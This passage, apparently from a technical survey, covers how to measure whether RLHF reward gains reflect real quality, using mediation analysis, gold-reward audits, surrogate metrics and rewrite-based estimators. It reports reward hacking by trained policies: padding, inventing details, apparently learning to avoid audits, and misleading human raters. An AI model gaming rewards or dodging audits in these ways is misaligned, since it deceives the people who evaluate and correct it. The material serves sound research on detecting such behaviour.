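The extra words didn't improve quality in either the old or the new answers. The answers improved through other features. The pure direct effect was only slightly larger on the proxy reward than on the gold reward, so nearly all of the proxy gain that the gold reward doesn't match comes from the two parts that involve length.

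If the gold rewards were instead 0, 0.5, 0.3 and 1.0, the same as the proxy rewards, length would still account for 50% or 70% of the proxy gain. There would be no rent, though, because the longer answers would be better. Mediation analysis shows how much of a gain came through a feature such as length, but only a separate measure of quality can show whether that part of the gain reflects better answers.

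### Answers that neither policy wrote

Two of the four rewards are easy to get. The developer has both policies answer the same prompts and averages the scores for each policy, which gives $R_{00}$ for the old policy and $R_{11}$ for the new one. The other two rewards require old answers at the new length and new answers at the old length, which neither policy writes. For each prompt, an editor lengthens the old policy's answer to match the new policy's, and shortens the new policy's answer to match the old one's. A policy can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the averages should cover several answers per prompt from each policy.

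Pearl, crediting Robins and Greenland, notes that the same measurement in medicine would mean testing each patient twice, once with the treatment and once without.

An editor can bring the old answer to the new length in more than one way. Lengthening the short reply about ibuprofen with useful warnings might earn a different reward from lengthening it with padding, so the editor should add the kind of words that the new policy added. Cutting has the same problem, because deleting sentences without regard to their content will remove facts as well as padding.

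Aalen and colleagues make the more basic objection that a definition should not rest on manipulations nobody could carry out, such as giving a patient HIV drugs while keeping the amount of virus in the blood at its untreated level. This objection mostly doesn't apply to length, because people can lengthen and shorten texts. It applies more strongly to a feature such as "sounds knowledgeable", which an editor can hardly change without also changing what the answer says.

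A simpler comparison sets every answer to one length, say 300 words, and compares the two policies there. Statisticians call the difference a controlled direct effect, and it depends on the length chosen. In the example, if every old answer has 200 words and every new one 400, the controlled direct effect is 0.3 at 200 words and 0.5 at 400. It is useful for ranking policies at equal length, but it does not measure what share of a gain came through length. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has an effect at a fixed dose of aspirin, but its natural direct effect is zero because the patient would have taken no aspirin without treatment.

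### When length is only observed

Editing thousands of answers takes work, and developers may have only a log of old and new answers with their lengths and rewards. They can then estimate the parts with two regressions. Let $T$ be 0 for the old policy and 1 for the new one, $M$ the length and $R$ the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid T] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R \mid T, M] = \theta_0 + \theta_1 T + \theta_2 M + \theta_3 TM.$$

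The pure indirect effect is then $\theta_2\beta_1$, the pure direct effect is $\theta_1 + \theta_3\beta_0$, and the interaction is $\theta_3\beta_1$. In the example, with length in hundreds of words, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are both 2 and $\theta_1$ is 0.1. Each extra 100 words adds 0.25 to the reward for the old policy's answers and 0.35 for the new policy's, so $\theta_2$ is 0.25 and $\theta_3$ is 0.1. The pure indirect effect is therefore 0.5, the pure direct effect is 0.3, and the interaction is 0.2. An analyst who leaves out the product term $TM$ assumes that the interaction is zero.

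These estimates have a causal meaning only under four assumptions:

1. No unmeasured variable affects both which policy wrote an answer and the answer's reward.
2. No unmeasured variable affects both which policy wrote an answer and the answer's length.
3. Among answers from the same policy, no unmeasured variable affects both length and reward.
4. The update does not change any variable that affects both length and reward.

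Giving both policies the same prompts removes hidden causes of which policy wrote an answer, but many hidden causes of both length and reward remain. For example, more thorough answers to the same prompt tend to be both longer and better, so part of the reward for thoroughness will look like a reward for length.

Patients' general health causes the same problem in drug trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of 12 breast-cancer trials with 11,955 patients who received drugs before surgery. Patients whose detectable cancer was eliminated by the drugs relapsed, progressed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But across trials, a treatment's effect on the share of such patients explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse, progression or death. Comparing only individual patients would have suggested a much stronger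 relationship between the two effects.

Naimi (2014) reviews the long dispute over whether natural effects are worth estimating. These effects combine a patient's outcome under one treatment with the mediator's value under another, and no patient experiences both. Statisticians call such quantities cross-world, and a trial on two separate groups cannot test the assumptions behind them. The problem is milder with policies, because a developer can record both policies' answers to each prompt and build the missing combination. But someone who has only a log relies on the same kind of assumption as the medical researcher.

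### Correlated features and the recanting witness

In another invented case, an update adds two facts to each answer, at 50 words per fact, plus 100 words of padding. The reward model adds 0.1 for every 100 words and 0.2 for every fact. Reward rises by 0.6, of which 0.2 comes from the 200 extra words and 0.4 from the facts themselves.

Suppose the log records length but not facts, and answers from the same policy differ in how many facts they contain but hardly at all in padding. Each additional fact then comes with 50 more words and 0.25 more reward, so reward seems to rise by 0.5 per 100 words. The analyst therefore attributes a gain of 1.0 to the 200 extra words, five times their true effect. Since the total gain was only 0.6, the direct effect is estimated at −0.4, wrongly implying that everything else the policy learned lowered its reward.

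The number of facts causes this trouble because it affects reward both through length and on its own. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call a variable a recanting witness, a term from a 2005 paper by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl, if it lies both on the path under study and on a path that bypasses the mediator. To isolate the effect through length, the number of facts would have to take its new value where it determines length and its old value where it affects reward on its own, but no answer in the log has both values at once.

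If the facts are recorded, a regression that includes them gives the true 0.1 per 100 words in this case, provided that padding varies enough, because the effects of words and facts add. That regression would not be enough if the reward for extra words depended on the number of facts. Pearl gives an example with the same structure, in which the effect along one route cannot be estimated even when every variable is measured and there are no hidden causes.

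Editing removes only some of the difficulty. An editor can pad an old answer with 200 words that contain no facts and measure how much the padding changes the reward. But 100 of the words that the new policy added did carry facts, and nobody can add those words without adding the facts. It is better to ask a narrower question, either by treating facts and length as one joint mediator and measuring the gain through both, or by defining padding as words that add no facts and measuring the gain through padding alone. Padding is the more relevant mediator if the developer suspects that the policy pads its answers.

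Statisticians have also proposed a weaker quantity, the interventional effect. It gives each patient a mediator value drawn at random from everyone under the other treatment, rather than the value that patient would have had under that treatment. It can still be estimated when the treatment changes a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. But in its original form, its direct and indirect parts do not add up to the total effect, so it cannot give shares of a gain.

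A similar problem arises when the mediators are several features that tend to change together, such as length, headings and bullet points. If we split the gain separately for each feature, the shares overlap and can add up to far more or less than 100%. Changing several features at once also introduces interactions among them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect of a set of network components is the sum of their separate effects plus one interaction for every group of two or more. Ten features have 1,013 such groups, too many to measure by hand.

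### A mediation analysis of an AI tutor

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies mediation analysis to a reinforcement learning policy that chose practice problems for high-school students learning Python in Taipei. The policy was not a language model. The outcome was a written exam taken without AI help, which is closer to a gold reward than to a proxy.

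The researchers randomly assigned students to either problems the policy chose or a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Everyone had the same lessons and chatbot tutor. The main analysis included 770 students. After about five months, those with personalized sequences scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam. The researchers then asked whether the gain came from engagement, which they measured as total time on the platform and, in a separate analysis, as total attempts at problems.

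| Effect on exam score, in standard deviations | Through total time | Through total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect (95% interval) | 0.193 (0.137 to 0.252) | 0.153 (0.108 to 0.200) |
| Direct effect (95% interval) | −0.031 (−0.170 to 0.109) | 0.009 (−0.109 to 0.139) |
| Total effect (95% interval) | 0.162 (0.034 to 0.298) | 0.162 (0.037 to 0.297) |

Time on the platform accounts for 119% of the gain, because the estimated direct effect is slightly negative. Chung and colleagues attribute the excess over 100% to chance variation and the opposite signs of the direct and mediated parts, and conclude that engagement explains essentially all of the gain. The 95% interval for the share runs from 57% to 511%, so the exact share is very uncertain. The number of attempts, analyzed separately, accounts for 94%. The two measures can't each explain nearly all of the gain independently. Students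 who make more attempts also spend more time, so the two analyses largely count the same effect twice.

The study randomized the order of problems but not the time students spent, and more persistent students may work longer on the platform and also study more elsewhere. Chung and colleagues adjusted for background, earlier programming experience, school and stated motivation, and then tested how much hidden confounding their result could withstand. They measured this confounding with $\rho$, the correlation between the parts of study time and exam score that their models do not explain. The indirect effect falls to zero when $\rho$ reaches about 0.3, which would happen if a hidden trait explained 30% of the remaining variation in both study time and exam scores and moved them in the same direction. Persistence might plausibly do that, and the researchers do not insist on a causal reading.

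Two further problems affect the interpretation of the 0.193. The regression for exam scores has no product term, so it assumes that an extra hour of practice helped both groups equally. But a well-chosen sequence might make each hour more useful, which would be an interaction between sequence and study time. Students with personalized sequences also had more productive conversations with the chatbot, asking for explanations more often and for answers less often. Such conversations could both keep students on the platform longer and teach them more per hour, which would make them a recanting witness. A trial that randomized study time as well as the order of problems would remove the confounding from persistence, but it would measure the policy's effect at fixed amounts of study, not the share of the original gain that came from studying longer.

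## Checking whether quality rose with reward

The first test compares the gain in reward with the gain on a measure of quality that training did not use. A developer keeps a few hundred prompts out of training, has the old and new policies answer them, and scores every answer with both the reward model and a more trusted judge, whose score is called the gold reward. Both scores have to be on a common scale. Saving the policy at intervals and scoring each version also helps, since quality can stop improving halfway through a run while reward keeps climbing.

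### How gold reward changes over a run

In 2022 Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the way gold reward rises and then falls under optimization. They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. They also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which an unchanged policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gold reward followed

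$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 for best-of-$n$ sampling. Gold reward then peaks at 1.25 when $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and falls back to zero at $d = 5$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000.

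For the same gain, reinforcement learning increases KL divergence from the initial policy much more than best-of-$n$ sampling does, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their curves look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Above that number, more data led to higher gold reward and less over-optimization. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but the gap between their proxy and gold rewards was almost the same as for smaller ones.

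Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much real gain a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $K$ for the KL divergence, $M$ for the number of comparisons in the preference data and $p$ for the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The gain in gold reward is then at most

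$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The best of $N$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. If $p$ is 0.01, the gain is at most about 3.3 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and about 4.5 with a million. A hundred times more data raises the limit by only 37%. With 10,000 comparisons, moving the policy beyond a KL divergence of about 5.3 nats cannot raise the limit further.

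In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in gold reward. The ceiling is less reliable than the shape because the model assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about a third, whereas real reward models generalize to new answers.

### The capture index in small open models

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues ran the comparison on policies and reward models with 1 to 2 billion parameters from three open model families (Qwen, Llama and OLMo). They trained all the reward models on preference data from the same pool. The Qwen reward models learned faster, so the researchers gave them less data. This brought all three families to about 80% accuracy on new pairs, so that differences between runs would not simply reflect a better reward model.

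The gold reward was the average score from two larger reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Judges from another model family, Google's Gemma 4, agreed with it on about 86% of test pairs. The reinforcement learning runs paired Qwen and Llama policies with Qwen and Llama reward models in every combination. Each run lasted 600 steps, and every ten steps the policy answered 500 prompts it had not trained on. The researchers fixed their main analyses in advance and logged later changes.

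In symbols, their capture index is

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p},$$

where $\Delta z_g$ is the gain in gold reward and $\Delta z_p$ the gain in proxy reward, both in standard deviations. An index of 0 means that the gold reward kept pace. At 1 the gold reward has not risen, and above 1 it has fallen. Wang and colleagues computed the index only when the proxy gain was at least 0.25, because dividing by a small gain makes the ratio unstable.

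By the end of training, the index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies. The researchers attribute the difference to the weaker Llama starting policy, which left less real quality for training to gain. In one Qwen run, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 by step 600. Gold reward peaked at step 370 and stayed flat, so nearly all the proxy reward gained after that was rent. A single figure for the whole run doesn't show this change, which matters when deciding when to stop training.

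Gold reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak, much less than in the collapse that Gao and colleagues saw. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had switched off in most of their runs. Measuring from the peak can overstate a fall, because the highest of many noisy points is partly luck. In simulations with no real decline, comparing the highest point with the end of the curve gave an average fall of 0.09, or 0.02 when the curve was smoothed first.

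More preference data helped considerably. When the researchers picked the best of 64 answers, the capture index averaged 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. The index was almost the same whether or not the policy and the reward model came from the same family, although reward models scored their own family's answers slightly higher from the start.

### Gold checks during training

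A gold reward that is too expensive for every answer can still check some of them during training. Wang and colleagues tested this by auditing a random share of answers. An answer that escaped the audit received its ordinary proxy reward, while an audited answer received

$$z_g - F\max(0,\ \rho - \tau),$$

where $z_g$ is its gold reward, $\rho$ is its rent, $\tau$ is a tolerance and $F$ is the fine for each unit of rent above the tolerance. Take an answer with a proxy reward of 2.0 and a gold reward of 0.5, so that its rent is 1.5, and let the tolerance be 0.5. With $F = 5$, an audit changes its reward from 2.0 to −4.5.

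The researchers varied how often they audited, adjusting the fine to keep its expected size the same. The Gemma judges then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's.

| Share of answers audited | Fine $F$ | Wins against starting policy | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
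| All | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. Each tenfold increase in frequency raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). This may be partly because a rare, very large penalty lets a few answers dominate an update.

Audits at 2% halved the capture index but raised the win rate by only 0.6 points. Once the gold reward enters training, the policy can learn to score well with the gold judge too, so a low capture index is no longer good evidence of quality. A developer who audits with one gold judge therefore needs a second one for the final comparison.

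Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only suspicious answers, those that the policy's reward model scored well above a reward model from another family. These targeted audits reached a win rate of 73.1%, but the gain per audit was no larger than with random audits, and the share of answers audited grew from 5% to 8.2% as the policy changed. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which is consistent with the policy learning to avoid audits. However, the difference from random audits could be due to chance (3.6%, interval −0.2% to 7.6%).

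### Gold judges that share the proxy's biases

A gold judge that shares only part of the reward model's bias can still hide much of the reward gained from spurious features. Suppose training raises proxy reward by 1.0 but true quality by only 0.2, and the rest of the gain comes from a more confident tone. If the gold judge favours confidence half as strongly as the reward model does, its score rises by 0.2 for the real improvement and 0.4 for the tone. The capture index is then 1 − 0.6/1.0 = 0.4, when it should be 0.8.

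Agreement among judges is only limited evidence that quality rose. The two gold reward models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* had a correlation of 0.925, and judges from other families mostly agreed with them. But all of these judges were language models, and none was trained to be an expert on every topic in the prompts. Comparing their judgments would not expose a preference that most language models share.

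One of the paper's results shows how gold reward and outside judges' preferences can diverge. The researchers trained a policy on the lower of two scores from reward models of different families, hoping that it would be harder to exploit both. They did not use the gold reward in this training. The final gold reward was higher than in ordinary training (1.78 against 1.67), and the capture index fell from 0.41 to 0.22. But the Gemma judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's only 61.4% of the time, down from 66.6%, and the answers had grown from an average of 424 tokens (words or parts of words) to 728. The drop in win rate is uncertain because there were only two such runs and their win rates varied, but someone who had only the gold reward would have had no reason to doubt the improvement.

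A different kind of measure is safer, where one exists. Unit tests can check whether a program works, and an answer key can check whether a factual answer is correct, without rewarding tone or formatting. For open-ended requests, developers usually ask people to judge the answers.

### Human raters whom training makes easier to mislead

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether people can still judge a policy's answers reliably after RLHF. The policies answered questions about long stories or attempted programming problems. People typically had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers. RLHF did not make the policies more accurate, but it raised the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, by 24.1% on the stories and 18.3% on the programs. A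 developer who relied only on these verdicts would have believed that the answers had improved.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the code and attributed much of the result to the set-up. The code cut each story so short that, according to a check with GPT-4o, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story. The policy therefore could not learn to answer most questions correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so persuasion was the main way to gain reward.

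Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the story experiments with full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as proxy reward increased. With the newer model and shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose, so the shortened stories alone did not explain the original fall in accuracy. The original researchers defended the restrictions as realistic because human evaluators also work with limited information.

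The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It weakens the warning about human raters less, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Raters in the original experiment accepted more wrong answers from the trained policies, whatever caused the policies to write them. People who lack the information the reward model lacked can be fooled by the same persuasive mistakes. Raters for a final comparison should therefore have the source text and enough time to check it. Some of the questions should have known answers, so that the developer can measure how often raters are fooled before and after training.

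*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports ratings and faults rising together. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top rating. In a marketplace scenario, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements).

### Whether past gains in score predicted gains in quality

Measuring quality after every training run is slow, so developers would like to know when they can rely on a score that is quicker to compute. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at ICML 2026, frames the question as whether improvements in the score keep matching improvements in the target (here, quality) as optimization continues. One way to check is to look at many past changes for which someone measured both.

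*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy, a method from drug research, to products built on language models. Each change to the product, such as a new prompt or a different model, takes the place of a trial. A company measures the change's effect on an automatic evaluation, and measures its effect on users with an A/B test that randomly gives some users the old version and others the new. In RLHF, each training run would supply one pair of effects, its gain in reward and its gain in independently measured quality. The rewards would have to come from the same reward model or be on a common scale.

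The Prentice criterion says that the outcome should not depend on the treatment once the marker is known. It neither implies trial-level surrogacy nor follows from it, which Schultzberg proves with two constructions. In the first, every change raises the score by either 1 or 2 points, and independently raises or lowers the outcome by 1. Within each change, the outcome depends on the version only through the score, so the Prentice criterion holds. But a higher score goes with a better outcome in half of the changes and a worse one in the rest, so knowing that a change raised the score by 2 points doesn't help you predict whether it improved the outcome.

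In the second construction, every change raises the score and the outcome by exactly the same amount, so the gain in score predicts the gain in outcome perfectly. But the score for any single case is noisy, so if the change was an improvement, cases with equal scores still have better outcomes on average under the new version. This violates the Prentice criterion, even though the score would be an ideal guide to which changes to adopt. Comparing old and new answers with equal reward therefore can't replace comparing gains across many runs, or vice versa.

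### How noise hides a strong relationship

Schultzberg illustrates the statistics with a customer-support chatbot. The score is the share of replies graded correct in an evaluation, and the outcome is the share of customers whose problem stays solved without human help. Across changes to the chatbot, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points), and those on the outcome have a variance of 0.09. Their squared correlation, $R^2$, is 0.6, so effects on the score account for 60% of the variance in effects on the outcome.

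Nobody observes the true effects. Measurement error adds 1 to the variance of the score effects and 0.09 to the variance of the outcome effects. The share of the observed variance that is real is therefore 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 for the score and 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5 for the outcome. If the two errors are unrelated, the observed value is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24.$$

A team that plotted its past changes would find an $R^2$ of 0.24 and might abandon a useful score. Subtracting the known error variances before computing the correlation brings the estimate back to 0.6 on average if the record is large enough. In simulations with only 200 changes, a true $R^2$ of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the corrected estimate still typically missed by about 0.17.

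The correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, an assumption RLHF developers can easily violate. If they score the same answers with both the reward model and the gold judge, an unusually good batch raises both measured gains. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors made a true $R^2$ of 0.6 look like 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 made it look like 0.98. Using separate prompts for the two measurements avoids most of this problem.

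Mixing different kinds of change can also create a relationship that does not exist within any of them. Schultzberg gives an example in which one group of changes lowers both the score and the outcome on average, while another raises both. The $R^2$ between the two effects is zero within each group but 0.81 when the groups are combined. Small adjustments to a reward model and replacements of the whole base model might form two such groups, and the combined $R^2$ would then be useless for choosing among the small adjustments.

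### A judge that is less accurate on one version

Evaluating more answers reduces random noise, but it doesn't correct for a judge that makes different errors on the old and new versions. Suppose the old version answers 63% of requests correctly and the new one 65%. A language-model judge recognizes 90% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones, so it passes 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55% of the old answers. If it were equally accurate on the new answers, it would pass 60.25% of them. The measured gain would then be 1.7 points, which is smaller than the true gain of 2.0 but has the right sign.

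Suppose the new version has an unfamiliar style, and the judge recognizes only 87% of its correct answers. The judge then passes 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.3% of its answers, so a real improvement of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Evaluating more answers would only make this wrong result look more certain.

The opposite error is the greater danger after RLHF. If both versions are right 63% of the time, but the judge accepts 15% of the new version's wrong answers instead of 5%, the new version appears 3.7 points better. Persuasive mistakes would mislead human raters in the same way. Human experts can check for this error by grading a sample of answers from both versions, which shows how often the judge is right about each. A judge that is equally inaccurate on both is a much smaller problem, because it shrinks every gain by the same factor.

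### Ship, test or kill

Once a team has estimated the relationship between past effects, it can use Schultzberg's rule to decide what to do about a new gain in score. The team ships the change if the probability that it fails to help users is low enough, drops it if the probability that it helps is low enough, and otherwise runs an A/B test.

In the chatbot example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05. Each further point of measured gain in score raises the predicted effect on the outcome by about 0.093 points, so a gain of 2.94 predicts an effect of about 0.28. True effects scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22, which leaves a 10% chance that the effect is zero or negative. A team that accepts this risk ships changes with a measured gain above 2.94 and rejects those below −3.02. It would ship 14% of changes and reject 6%. The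 other 80% still need an A/B test, even though the relationship in this example is fairly strong.

These thresholds assume that the effects follow a normal distribution and that the next change resembles the earlier ones. In RLHF, the second assumption is weakest for the runs that have the highest proxy reward. Gold reward can rise with proxy reward early in optimization and fall later, so a relationship learned from short runs may reverse in a long one.

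Once the team uses the rule to ship high-scoring changes without a test, it also stops collecting the evidence about users that would expose such a reversal. Schultzberg simulated a product in which larger gains in the true score suddenly began to hurt the outcome. The simulated team kept shipping about 19 of every 150 changes under the rule, and 31% of these failed to help, although the rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%. Monitoring the changes that still went to A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of the simulations.

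The solution is to A/B test a random share of the changes that the rule would ship anyway. When the team tested 40% of them, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically within three or four rounds. These audits check whether the score is still a good guide to which changes to adopt, while the audits in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* correct a policy as it trains. Both benefit from random selection, because checking only what looks odd misses failures that look normal.

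Schultzberg also applied the method to real data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of experiments with alternative headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the corrected $R^2$ was 0.023. Noise would have reduced the true value by only about a third, so it was not the main reason for the low $R^2$. The estimated threshold for shipping a change was a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so under the rule every change went to an A/B test.

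The weak result is unsurprising, because a headline that withholds the article's point may attract more clicks than a clear one. The result shows that the method can be used to identify an irrelevant score even when that score is measured precisely. It is not evidence that automatic evaluations generally fail, and a score designed to predict clicks might have done better.

### Calibrating a cheap judge against trusted labels

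A developer who can afford some trusted labels for the new policy has less need for a history of similar changes. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose scoring all answers with a cheap judge and a small share of them with a trusted one as well. They use the answers with both scores to fit a curve $f$ that predicts the trusted score from the cheap one. The curve can also include answer length as an input, which helps if the cheap judge overrates long answers.

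A curve fitted on the old policy's answers may not suit the new policy's. To check, the developer collects trusted scores for perhaps 50 to 200 of the new answers and averages $Y - f(S)$, where $Y$ is the trusted score and $S$ the cheap one. If the calibrated judge gives the new policy an average of 0.80, but the trusted scores in the sample average 0.06 below the predictions, a simple correction lowers the estimate to 0.74. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to refit the curve with trusted scores for the new policy's answers or, failing that, to report no absolute score.

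The test of the method used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. It covered the original policy and four new ones, one of which was made to write confusing, low-quality answers. The curve fitted on the original policy's answers gave accurate averages for the other three new policies. For the low-quality policy, the average was too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the check detected this error.

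Calibration improved the ranking of policies only modestly. The cheap judge's raw scores ranked 90.9% of pairs correctly, against 94.4% after calibration that included length. Estimates of absolute quality improved much more. The 95% confidence intervals from raw scores never contained the true value, while those from the full method did about 95% of the time (excluding the deliberately bad policy). In the same experiments, statistically reweighting the old policy's answers ranked policies no better than chance, so the new policy has to generate fresh answers.

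This check is weaker than the Prentice criterion because it only requires the average error to be zero. A judge that overrates long answers and underrates short ones by the same amount can pass. Comparing the errors separately at low and high scores, or for different kinds of prompt, would catch some of these cases. The trusted judge in the main experiment was also a language model, GPT-5, so the results show that a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one, but not that either agrees with people. In a programming experiment that used unit tests as the trusted measure, GPT-4o-mini significantly overrated its own code even after calibration.

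Schultzberg's method and this one suit different situations. Calibration requires trusted labels for each new policy but does not require the next training run to resemble earlier ones, so it is the better choice for a developer with only a few runs. A company that makes hundreds of similar changes can learn from past ones instead of labelling each new one. If the outcome takes months to appear or depends on what users do after reading an answer, graded answers may not capture it, and the company still needs experiments with users.

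### The same gap from different behaviour

None of these comparisons shows which feature caused a gap between reward and quality. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the Qwen policies ended with almost the same capture index whether they trained against the Qwen reward model (0.41) or the Llama one (0.43), but they learned very different habits. Those trained against the Qwen reward model invented details 97% of the time when asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist, compared with 17% for those trained against the Llama one. On ordinary factual questions, the policies trained against the Llama reward model failed to give an answer 67% of the time, usually because they explained how to look it up instead, compared with 10% for those trained against the Qwen one.

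A small gap does not rule out a spurious feature either. Suppose padding adds 0.3 to the proxy reward and nothing to the gold reward, while better explanations add 0.3 to the gold reward and nothing to the proxy. The two gains are equal and the capture index is zero, although all the proxy gain came from padding.

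## Measuring what a reward model responds to by rewriting answers

A developer who suspects that length caused part of a gap between reward and quality can start by measuring the sensitivity of the reward model alone to length. Sensitivity here is the change in the model's score when an answer gets longer but is otherwise unchanged.

The quickest estimate requires no new text. The developer sorts a set of scored answers into long and short ones and compares the averages. If $w^i$ is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and there are $n_1$ long answers and $n_0$ short ones, the naive estimate is

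$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w^i=1} r(x^i,y^i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w^i=0} r(x^i,y^i).$$

This comparison is misleading because long and short answers usually differ in other ways too. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, whatever the length. If 80% of the long answers are correct but only 50% of the short ones are, the long answers score 0.3 higher on average, so the reward model appears to reward length.

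### The average treatment effect of a feature

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, treat the feature as if it were a drug. They define its average treatment effect as

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y(1)) - r(X,Y(0))\big],$$

where $X$ is a prompt and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of one answer, identical except that $Y(1)$ has the feature and $Y(0)$ lacks it. In the example above the ATE is zero, because lengthening an answer without changing its correctness leaves the score alone.

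The average effect can also cover only some of the answers. The effect on the treated (ATT) is how much reward answers that have the feature would lose without it, and the effect on the untreated (ATU) is how much reward answers that lack the feature would gain from it. The two can differ a lot, just as lengthening an old policy's answers and shortening a new policy's answers can give different estimates of the effect of length.

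### Rewriting once, then rewriting again

Measuring how a feature affects the reward requires two versions of each answer, but only one exists. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write the second, with instructions to change only that feature, for instance by making the answer longer. The difference between the reward model's scores for the two versions is the single-rewrite estimate of the feature's effect.

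The weakness of this estimate is that language models change things that nobody asked them to change. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, for example. To show the damage, the researchers chose a feature that should not matter to a reward model, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then scrambled letters in 30% of the words, but only in reviews that did start with a vowel. One of these reviews went through the procedure as follows:

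| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

For this review, the single-rewrite estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. The two-point difference actually comes from the original's typos, which GPT-4o removed while changing the first word. Reber and colleagues therefore ask the rewriter to reverse its change, then compare the two rewrites. Both are free of typos, so the difference is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

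This double-rewrite estimate is what the name RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) refers to. Write $\text{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of answer $y$ that gives the feature the value $w$. Each answer then contributes

$$\delta = \begin{cases} r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the feature,} \\ r\big(\text{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

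The formula for $\delta$ does not use the original answer's score. Averaging $\delta$ over answers with the feature estimates the ATT, averaging over answers without it estimates the ATU, and averaging over all answers estimates the ATE.

### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that these averages are unbiased under two assumptions. They divide an answer's features, other than the target, into $z$, those the rewriter leaves alone (such as topic), and $\xi$, those it may change by accident (such as spelling).

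1. The accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions. A rewriter that fixes typos when it lengthens an answer must be just as likely to fix them when it shortens one.
2. The reward is a sum, $r = g(x,w,z) + h(x,\xi)$, so the accidental changes have the same effect on the score whatever the target feature is.

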